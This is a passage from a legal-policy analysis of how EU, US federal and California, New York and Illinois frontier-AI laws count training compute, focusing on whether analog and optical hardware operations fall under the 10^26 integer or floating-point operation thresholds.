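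Erben and colleagues note that the 6PD formula omits steps such as normalization and element-wise addition because they make up a very small share of the compute. In a hybrid run that does all the matrix multiplications on analog hardware, these steps are most of what remains digital. A digital-only count of that run would therefore exclude the matrix multiplications that 6PD counts and consist mostly of operations that 6PD leaves out.

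A developer could resist this result by pointing out that the Commission's annex introduces the method as an estimate of the operations "performed", and arguing that an analog array performs none. Erben and colleagues give this argument some support. For BitNet, a type of network with one-bit weights, they recommend counting the operations actually performed instead of their full-precision equivalents, and suggest that the factor of 6 could fall to as little as 0.16.

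The study's calculation, however, compares energy use rather than counting operations. It divides 6 by about 38, the ratio of the energy of one multiplication and one addition in 16-bit arithmetic (7.66 picojoules) to that of the same pair in BitNet (0.20 picojoules). The number of operations is the same in both cases. Applied to analog hardware, this reasoning would reduce a run's count in proportion to the energy it saved, even though the resulting model might be just as capable. It is also hard to reconcile with the study's advice to count all operations equally regardless of precision. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and the annex contains no exception of this kind.

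6PD also ignores attention, which is a more practical weakness. A footnote in the annex is meant to limit the formula to models for which attention is negligible, but it seems to contain a mistake. It compares the number of parameters with one twelfth of the context length, but the relevant quantity in the formulas of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues is the model's width. A model with billions of parameters passes the footnote's test at any realistic context length, even one at which attention accounts for most of the operations. Developers can avoid the problem by using the general formula and counting the operations in a full pass directly.

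The effect is often small, because developers do most of their training on shorter texts. Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8×10^25 operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 with a detailed one. About 5 percent of that model's training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

### Paragraph 125 and numerical precision

Under paragraph 125, providers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", whichever method they use. An 8-bit floating-point multiplication therefore counts as much as a 32-bit one, although a chip can do several 8-bit multiplications in the time it takes to do one 32-bit multiplication. Erben and colleagues justify equal counting by pointing out that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations.

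It is less clear whether the paragraph covers integer arithmetic. "All operations" might include it, but an 8-bit integer is not a lower-precision floating-point number. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of large AI companies, explicitly refers to training with "floating point or integer operations" and recommends counting any numerical operation the same. Erben and colleagues built on that guidance in their advice to the Commission, so the officials who drafted the annex probably knew the broader wording. They may have chosen their narrower phrase deliberately, or they may have been thinking only of the formats that companies commonly use.

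Researchers who compile such figures don't treat the distinction between integer and floating-point operations as important. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its database reports integer operations instead of floating-point ones for older models that used integer arithmetic. The architecture-based formula, 6PD, also gives the same result for integer training as for any other. But paragraph 125 cannot settle whether integer operations count, because guidelines cannot extend the definition in Article 3(67). The hardware-based method also has a gap for integer training, because it requires H in floating-point operations per second and chipmakers rate integer arithmetic separately.

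Under paragraph 125, a developer using analog hardware cannot argue that a multiplication with an effective precision of 4 bits should count as a quarter of a 16-bit one. But the paragraph applies only to operations, and whether a current through a resistor is one depends on the Act's definition.

### The 30 percent margin

Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A reported figure of 8×10^24 operations therefore allows for a true value between 5.6×10^24 and 1.04×10^25, and the upper end of that range is above the systemic-risk threshold.

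This tolerance is tight compared with the disagreement between the two standard methods. Erben and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If a provider reports the lower of two estimates that differ by this factor, the higher one is 40 percent above it and outside the tolerance. If the provider reports the higher one, the lower one is 29 percent below it and just within the tolerance. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates as a check on honesty, whereas the Commission lets providers choose one. The check would be much less useful for analog hardware, because the hardware-based estimate either depends on an assumed H or reproduces 6PD.

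The 30 percent margin is far too small to cover the difference between counting methods. In the earlier example of a single large array, equivalent operations outnumber output conversions by a factor of 8,192. A count that leaves out the analog part can stay within the margin only if that part is small. If analog hardware does up to 23 percent of a run's arithmetic, the equivalent-operation count is no more than 30 percent above the digital-only count. If it does a third, the share of any one of the three parts of 6PD, the equivalent-operation count is 50 percent above the digital-only count.

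Even below 23 percent, a provider could not safely use the margin to leave out work it knows about. The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult, for instance before training has finished. A provider that knows how many multiplications its arrays carried out does not have that difficulty. If it believes the law does not count those multiplications, it should argue that openly.

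Under the guidelines, providers should document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. If they notify the Commission, they should report the amount of compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and describe any approximations. A developer that assigned its analog arrays a peak speed of zero would have to disclose that assumption.

A developer that considers itself below the threshold doesn't notify the Commission, so its assumptions may stay in its own files. The Commission can still obtain them through its AI Office, which supervises these providers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider's technical documentation must cover computational resources and energy consumption, and the office can request it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August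 24, 2026.

The timing of the estimate is another reason to start from the model. Providers should estimate cumulative compute before the large pretraining run begins, then monitor it during training. Before the run, a developer knows the planned number of parameters and tokens, but may not know how often a new analog machine will need recalibration or how much of the time it will be idle.

### Legal weight and later guidance

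The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, while still assessing each case individually. If a developer reports a digital-only count, the Commission is therefore likely to cite the 6PD formula.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the annex since publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the official download page, still lists the text under its original date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text, so these dates are more likely errors than signs of a new version. The General FAQ repeats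 the thresholds but does not explain how to count operations on any hardware.

No reply to the public consultation is known to have mentioned analog or optical processors, although the April 2025 draft already offered both methods and described the hardware-based one in terms of GPU usage, as Mondaq's *Clarifying obligations under the AI Act* shows. The debate was about whether to count operations at all. FIZ Karlsruhe's *GPAI Consultation*, a reply from a German research-information institute, rejected the measure as imprecise, time-consuming and an incentive to avoid regulation. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepted compute as an imperfect measure for the time being and proposed a capabilities-based alternative alongside it.

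Wouter Seinen, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, came closest to raising the hardware question when he remarked that the approach, unlike most European technology laws, does not appear "technology neutral". The criticism fits the hardware-based formula better than the architecture-based one. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when technological developments require it. It could close the gap by explaining how to set H for a device that executes no floating-point operations.

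## The 2023 US executive order and the federal texts that followed

The EU AI Act measures training compute only in floating-point operations, so a developer that trains a model entirely in integers might not fall under the EU presumption. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) instead counted "integer or floating-point operations", and later federal texts either repeated that phrase or loosened it. No federal rule in force in December 2026 imposes duties based on an operation count, but three states have written the phrase into law and a bill in Congress would bring it back at the federal level.

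### Three interim conditions

Section 4.2(a) of the order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing potential "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to report their training activities, their protections for model weights and their red-team test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

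The definition of a dual-use foundation model contains no operation count. The numbers appear in section 4.2(b), which set the technical conditions for reporting:

| What had to be reported | Threshold | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | none |
| A model trained on biological data | more than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations | training used "primarily biological sequence data" |
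| A computing cluster | theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second | machines in one data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

These conditions were temporary. The secretary was to define "the set of technical conditions" after consulting other departments, and then update it regularly. The section did not require the secretary to keep operations as the measure, so one Commerce Department rule could have added analog hardware or replaced the count. The European Commission has less freedom under the AI Act because it cannot change the definition of a floating-point operation.

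A hybrid training run would have reached the order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations first. By the 6PD rule, a model with 10 billion parameters passes that number after about 1.7 trillion tokens. In the Commission's guidelines, the same number only indicates that a model is general-purpose, whereas in the order it triggered a reporting duty by itself. A dispute over how to count analog operations would therefore have mattered even for a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run.

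The cluster threshold is a speed, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that theoretical maximum, running at full speed, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 of the A100 chips from the introduction's example. The order did not specify a number format, so an owner could roughly halve the rated speed of the same machines by choosing 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic.

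### What "integer" settled for digital chips

Section 3(m) of the White House's 2023 order defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, defines the term almost identically. Section 3(r) of the order also defines an integer operation, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving only integers", but the AI Act has no counterpart. The shared wording slightly strengthens the case that the EU left integers out on purpose, though its drafters may have taken only the definition their threshold needed.

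With both definitions in place, a developer gains nothing by switching number formats. Suppose a company trains a model using 6×10^25 operations in 8-bit integers and 5×10^25 in floating point. The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is most naturally read as covering their sum, 1.1×10^26, which puts the run above the 10^26 threshold. The phrase could also be read to mean that each kind must pass 10^26 separately, but a developer could then split the work evenly and do nearly 2×10^26 operations without crossing the threshold, which seems unlikely to have been the intent.

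The two definitions also cover formats that fit neither label neatly. In fixed-point arithmetic, for example, a chip can store 2.75 as the whole number 11 with a scale factor of 1/4. Multiplying two such values counts whether the definitions apply to the stored numbers or to the values they represent. It is an integer operation on the first reading and a floating-point operation on the second, because 2.75 equals 11 × 2^-2 and so belongs to the subset of real numbers in the floating-point definition.

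### What it left open for analog hardware

An analog multiplication counts under only one of those two tests. If the test applies to the values represented, an array whose input converter supplies whole-number levels and whose output converter returns whole numbers has multiplied integers. If it applies to the physical quantities inside the machine, the same array has handled voltages, conductances and currents, which are neither integers nor floating-point numbers.

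The second test is harder to dismiss because an integer operation must involve "only" integers, whereas the broad reading of the AI Act relies on the looseness of "involving". Adding integer operations to the threshold therefore helps least with a machine that combines analog arrays with purely integer digital circuits, which is also where the EU text is weakest.

Digital chips also do integer arithmetic with voltages, but they push every voltage back to one of two levels at each step, so the stored number stays exact. In an analog array, a current that should represent 16 may represent 15.8 or 16.3 until the output converter rounds it, so during the multiplication the array holds only an approximation of an integer. This distinction seems real, but it concerns how the machine works and has little to do with the purpose of the reporting duty.

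Other wording in the order favors counting the analog work. The threshold applies to a model trained using "a quantity of computing power", which supports the same comparison with horsepower as the AI Act. Section 4.2(c), on foreign customers of US cloud companies, gives slightly stronger support. It covers a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations, which sounds more like a property of the mathematics than a record of what a chip executed. A developer could answer that training on analog hardware does not require those operations. Neither phrase is decisive, but together they make the equivalent-operation count a reasonable reading of the order.

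Clusters are more difficult because the 6PD rule doesn't help. A cluster has a theoretical maximum speed before anyone trains a model on it, so someone has to assign the analog arrays a speed. A cluster of the 4,096 by 4,096 arrays from the previous section's example would need about 300,000 of them to reach 10^20 equivalent operations per second. If only output conversions counted, it would need 2.4 billion.

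### Two Commerce Department rules

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule under the order. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for training runs but changed the unit to "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". For clusters, it used the same unit per second.

The order counts only integer and floating-point operations, but the proposal introduces them with "e.g.", making them examples of a wider category that could also include analog multiplications. Of the federal wordings, the proposal's would have given the department the best textual basis for counting a hybrid run in full.

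The wider category would still have left room for argument. American courts often interpret a general term in light of the examples beside it, and both examples here are discrete steps on stored numbers. Like the AI Act's definition, the category also leaves open whether a whole matrix-vector multiplication counts as one operation or millions.

The proposal never became a final rule. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended the instruction to collect the reports.

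A week before that, the outgoing administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which set export controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold for model weights was 10^26 "computational operations". In an export rule, the count determines whether a company needs a license to send model weights abroad, so an exporter that left out its analog multiplications would have risked an export violation, not just a missing report. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

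### Order 14409 and classified tests

The current administration has chosen a measure that does not depend on hardware. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order, signed on June 2, does not mention operations.

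The same tests would apply to a model trained on optical or analog hardware as to any other, so its developer would have no reason to argue about how to count operations. But the designation has much milder consequences than those in the 2023 order. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and section 3(c) rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory license or permit.

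A company can check its own plans against an operation count but not against a classified threshold, although the voluntary framework would let it ask the government about a model still in development. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1, 2026 as the deadline for defining a covered model. IAPS, a think tank, points out that the order leaves open which factors will determine whether a model is covered and how much of this the public will learn. Officials could in principle use training compute to choose which models to test first, in which case they would face the same counting problem out of public view.

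The tests also cover a narrower range of dangers. A model trained on biological sequences could have exceeded the 2023 order's lower threshold without showing any significant cyber capability. The broader case for replacing operation counts with capability tests is covered with the proposals for reform.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, the old phrase returned in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than a set number of "integer or floating-point operations". The copy on Trahan's website, dated July 22, gives that number as "10✖26", which literally means 260, a number any training run would exceed. This is plainly a typesetting error, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*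 (2026) gives 10²⁶.

The summary also shortens the phrase to "operations", without naming a kind. This suggests that the sponsors did not particularly want to exclude other kinds, but a court would apply the words of the statute and give a summary little weight.

The bill defines 22 terms but omits "integer operation" and "floating-point operation", which is a more serious omission. The arguments about "involving" and "only" would disappear, and courts would start from what those terms ordinarily mean to people in the field. That favors a developer who counts only what its digital chips executed. However, the bill keeps the phrase "quantity of computing power" and includes in that quantity "computing" for the original run and for later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. "Computing" is broader than "operations" and describes fairly well what an analog array does.

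Counting later training can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9×10^25 equivalent operations, a third of them on analog arrays, and then applies reinforcement learning that takes 2×10^25 operations on digital chips. The total is 1.1×10^26 equivalent operations, which is above the threshold, but it falls to 8×10^25, below the threshold, if only digital operations count.

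Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, much more would depend on that difference than under the 2023 order. A frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. A "large" one, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for annual audits. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The dollar tests apply only to companies that already have a frontier model, so they don't guard against creative counting. A company that spends $20 billion but stays below the operation count would have none of these duties.

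Section 8, the bill's strongest power, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power also depends on the operation count, so the secretary could not name a hybrid model that falls below the threshold, however dangerous it is. As a partial exception, an order against one model would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights, without a separate operation test. The sponsors' summary mentions no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities.

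### A power to raise the number but not to change the unit

Section 3(f) of the bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, increase "the threshold quantity of computing power" by regulation. The official must review the threshold at least every two years and consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", among other things.

For ordinary chips, this makes some sense. When operations get cheaper, more companies pass 10^26, and some of their models may no longer be near the frontier. Analog hardware would create the opposite problem if courts read "operations" narrowly, because capable models would have lower official counts. Raising the threshold would exclude even more of them, and the section contains no power to lower it. More efficient algorithms have a similar effect on digital chips because they let developers build equally capable models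 with fewer operations. McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's models suggests this is already happening.

Section 3(f) also does not expressly allow the official to redefine the unit. The official is to set each threshold at a "level", which implies a number. Section 3(e) allows regulations on the format of reports, and these could require developers to explain how they counted. However, only developers that the act already covers have to file reports. The sponsors call the rulemaking authority "narrow" in their summary.

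The official could still publish an interpretation that counts analog work at its digital equivalent. But courts would treat it as an opinion, because since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The best argument for the interpretation is in section 3(f), which says that the thresholds should capture the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. As under the AI Act, that purpose favors the equivalent-operation count. It would be much simpler for Congress to add a definition while the bill is still a draft.

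### The bill's prospects and the states

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, lists its introduction and referral to two House committees on July 23 and nothing later. No vote appears to have followed by early December. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the next House will have a Democratic majority and that the sponsors' side is already rewriting the bill to protect stronger state rules.

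The proposal's June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year preemption clause, which would override state law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier-model laws as the targets.

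Since those laws use the same phrase as the bill, replacing them would not change what a developer has to count, but it could change who can fix the problem. If a state defined operations to include analog equivalents, a developer could challenge the definition as a new obligation in a preempted area. The state might answer that a model below the federal count is not "frontier AI", so the preemption clause does not cover it.

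Trahan's November revision would make this easier for the states. According to Broadband Breakfast, it calls for "floor preemption", which lets state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. A state definition that brings more models under the same duties would be more protective in an obvious sense, but the revision leaves unclear who would decide such questions.

No federal statute currently overrides the state laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules can implicitly displace state ones. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission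 has the authority to displace state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Until Congress passes such a law, a developer planning a hybrid run in the United States must rely on state law for a binding operation count.

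## State frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the phrase used in the revoked federal order. None of the laws defines either kind of operation. A court classifying an analog multiplication would therefore rely heavily on the legislature's purposes and any state agency rules, both of which differ among the states. New York also briefly used wording that suited analog hardware better.

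### What California counts

Section 22757.11(i) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

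California is not known to have issued anything like the European Commission's annex, with its formulas, exclusions and 30 percent margin. A developer could use the annex's 6PD rule, and a court might well find that reasonable, but California law does not require it. The definition also doesn't mention generating synthetic training data, so it is unclear whether that counts.

A company that modifies another developer's model apparently has to add the compute from the original training run to its own. If the original developer published a figure that covered only the digital operations in a hybrid run, the company would undercount too, perhaps without knowing it.

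The counting problem arises as soon as training starts, because a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or "intends to use", enough computing power to meet the definition. A company therefore needs a method that can count the operations in a planned training run.

### Literal words and liberal construction

Read literally, the definition favors a developer that counts only the operations its digital chips executed. It names two kinds of operation, and few engineers would describe a current through a resistor as either. The phrase "quantity of computing power" supports counting analog and optical computation too, as it does in the FRONTIER Act, but the definition still measures that quantity in operations.

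Section 5(b) somewhat strengthens the case for counting analog operations, because it requires the act to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". In the act's opening findings, the California Legislature declared a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A hybrid run that produces one of the most advanced models is what the legislators wanted to track. Counting its analog part at the digital equivalent would bring the model under the law, and few small companies behind the frontier would train anything that large.

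The developer has some good replies. Clauses like section 5(b) are common in California statutes, and courts use them to choose between plausible readings, not to add words. A September 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the bill's amendments, which suggests that legislators wanted a firm boundary. They also expected to return to the subject, since they found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

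That finding helps the developer less than it seems to, because it concerns less advanced models, not advanced models trained on unusual hardware. The reply about adding words is stronger, and fails only if the equivalent-operation count is already a plausible reading of the definition. It probably is, if the comparison with horsepower holds. A California court could reasonably accept the equivalent-operation count, but the clause does not guarantee that it would.

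### The yearly review of California's definitions

Section 22757.14 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The aim is to keep the definitions in line with technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

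In making these recommendations, the department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The equivalent-operation count does well on the first two criteria because the developer can calculate it from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. A digital-only count also depends on how the work is finally divided between analog and digital hardware. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.3×10^26 equivalent operations and assigns a third of them to analog arrays. Its planned digital-only count is 8.7×10^25, below the threshold. If the arrays prove unreliable and GPUs take over half of their work, the count rises to 1.08×10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer partway through training.

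The two counts are more evenly matched on outside verification. A cloud provider can estimate digital operations from its own records, while checking an equivalent-operation count requires the numbers of parameters and training tokens, which companies often keep secret. But the provider's records would not show how much of the training the analog arrays did, so the digital count is easier to verify but less informative.

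The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the California act's purposes. No federal definition is in force. The department could copy the EU's definition, but it would then face the same uncertainty about what "involving" and "mathematical operation" mean.

The first report had apparently not been published by early December 2026. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions until June 1. In August, the state's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature still listed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

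This review is easy to confuse with a separate set of recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced those recommendations on November 18. They propose state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. If the Legislature applied the baseline standards to every AI company, the operation count would not determine which companies had to follow them. The announcement does not discuss how to count training compute, and the proposals are not law.

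*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. The review would be a natural place to settle a counting method, before any company builds a large hybrid machine around one interpretation.

### The powers that SB 1047 would have given officials

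California's review can only produce recommendations. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General issue rules on the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly report. If a dispute over analog hardware arose today, the Legislature could amend the act, or a court could resolve it in a case brought by the Attorney General.

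The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given officials more discretion. A later text of the bill let the Government Operations Agency replace parts of the definition by regulation. If the agency had not acted by January 1, 2027, the bill's definition would have stayed in effect until it did. Another draft would have created a Board of Frontier Models and required the agency to update the definition every year. Under either version, officials could have addressed analog hardware without a new statute.

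The bill's spring 2024 drafts appear to have also covered models that developers could expect to perform about as well as those above the compute threshold. Under such a test, a developer would have little reason to dispute its operation count. However, nobody can apply the test with certainty before training, whereas SB 53 favors definitions that developers can apply in advance.

In his veto statement, Newsom seemed to favor testing models directly, asking for regulation informed by analysis of "AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The act he signed a year later defines frontier models by operations and contains no performance test. It also gives no official the power, which the European Commission has, to designate a model below the threshold.

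### New York's two wordings

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally used a broader unit. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", at a compute cost of more than $100 million.

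This is the same unit as in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, and it leaves more room for counting analog work because, as in that proposal, the two kinds of operation are only examples. The act's definition of an AI model also slightly supports a broad reading. It describes a model as using "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques", where "computational" refers to methods in general, not to steps on a digital chip.

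The cost test, however, would have made hybrid runs less likely to be covered. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations at 2024 prices implies that a run would have reached $100 million at about 1.4×10^26 operations. If analog hardware halved the price of the same calculations, that figure would have risen to about 2.9×10^26 equivalent operations. The New York State Senate bill based compute cost on average published prices for cloud computing, so a developer and the state might also have disagreed about how to price analog machines that no cloud company rents out.

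The first version had a separate route for models distilled from larger ones. A distilled model was a frontier model if the larger model was one under the main test and the distilled model cost more than $5 million in compute. The distilled model's own operation count would not have mattered, even if a company had trained it entirely on optical hardware.

Hochul signed the current version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the earlier article. The new article sets the threshold at "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" and drops both the cost test and the distillation route.

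The evidence suggests that the drafters wanted to match California, not to narrow the unit. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law-firm analysis, reports that Hochul signed the first version on the condition that lawmakers amend it in 2026, and describes the new definition as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's. New York's findings now also include "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI, as California's do. Removing the $100 million test also brought cheaper runs under the law, which drafters trying to narrow the definition would have been unlikely to do. Neither Hochul nor the bill's sponsors are known to have commented on the kinds of operation.

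A developer could still use this history in court. Judges often presume that legislators who change a statute's words intend to change its effect, and New York's legislators removed a general term and kept its two examples. The presumption is weaker when legislators replace a whole article to match another state's law. But New York did not copy California's liberal-construction clause or its finding about tracking the frontier. The developer's literal reading therefore has a better chance in New York than in California, unless New York's regulator acts first.

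### What New York's regulator could do

Section 1429 of the New York article authorizes a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Cooley points out that California's law contains no similar grant. The New York article doesn't define its two kinds of operation, so the office could adopt a rule on how to count them, such as one requiring developers to use 6PD for dense models.

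The office could not contradict the statute, and a developer would argue that a rule covering currents and light adds a third kind of operation. The office could reply that it is choosing how to measure computing power. New York courts have traditionally given some weight to an agency's interpretation when it depends on technical expertise, so the rule would have a fair chance of being upheld.

Requiring developers to disclose how they count operations would be legally safer. Under the New York State Senate text, the office may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement containing whatever information the office requires. But, as in the EU, a company that believes all its models are below the threshold would not file anything.

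The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and no rule on counting operations is known so far. From 2028, the office must also produce a yearly report in which it may recommend changes to the law.

### Illinois and the search for other thresholds

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, as Public Act 104-0538. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point ...". The state's online copy omits the superscript, printing the number as 1026. As in California and New York, the total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

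The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who trains, or begins to train, a frontier model using enough computing power, but it omits the words "intends to use". A developer could argue that it isn't covered until its running total passes 10^26 operations. A hybrid run reaches that total sooner under the equivalent-operation count than under the digital-only count, so the counting method could affect when the duties begin as well as whether they apply.

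Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, had broader wording as introduced. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 "computational operations, such as integer or floating-point operations", and also any model whose compute cost exceeded $100 million. Either condition was enough, whereas New York's first version required both. A model trained in a hybrid run with a compute cost above $100 million would therefore have met the Illinois bill's definition however its operations were counted. SB 315's narrower wording is only weak evidence that legislators meant to exclude analog operations, because so much of SB 315 follows the California and New York laws.

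Illinois's SB 315 contains no findings, liberal-construction clause or general rulemaking power, so an argument based on the law's purpose has less textual support there than in California or New York. The state's emergency management agency may recommend changes to the law in annual reports, the first due by January 1, 2029.

Illinois's audit requirement could expose a doubtful count. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all materials reasonably necessary for checking compliance. To judge whether a company has published the required documents for its frontier models, an auditor would almost certainly have to find out which of its models are frontier models. The audit would help only at companies that already accept that the law covers them.

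No other state is known to have enacted such a threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists the same three states as having frontier-AI oversight laws.

Lawyers' summaries of these laws can be misleading about the unit of compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes all three thresholds in "floating-point operations" and omits the word "integer". A developer training with 8-bit integers could wrongly conclude that its operations don't count.

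### Revenue tests and the operation count

All three laws distinguish large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, from other frontier developers. The revenue test determines how many duties a company has once it has met the operation threshold:

| Duty or penalty | No model above 10^26 operations | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
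|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each new frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework and risk-assessment summaries | No | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaking these rules | No | No | Yes |

Revenue alone never brings a company under these rules. A disputed analog count matters much less to a start-up than to an established company, because a start-up above the compute threshold has only the basic duties and does not face these civil penalties. However, the revenue test includes affiliates, so a small analog-computing company controlled by a large cloud provider would have to add its parent's revenue to its own.

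California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums are modest for a company that can afford a frontier training run, but a covered company must also publish a safety framework and, in Illinois, pay for audits.

Large companies will often already be frontier developers because they have trained another frontier model on digital chips. But the duties in the table apply only to frontier models, so a company could leave a hybrid model out of its safety framework if counting only digital operations put that model below 10^26. California's whistleblower rules are an exception because they cover catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's foundation models, regardless of how many operations each model took to train. An employee responsible for assessing such risks could warn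 the Attorney General about a dangerous hybrid model and be legally protected from retaliation, even if the company's count put the model below the threshold.

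## Optical processors used in training

The wording of these laws matters for optical hardware only if light does a substantial share of the arithmetic in a training run. In the largest known optical training experiments, on models of about a billion parameters, light has done very little of it. Light does most of the arithmetic in other experiments, but their networks are much smaller.

### Direct feedback alignment

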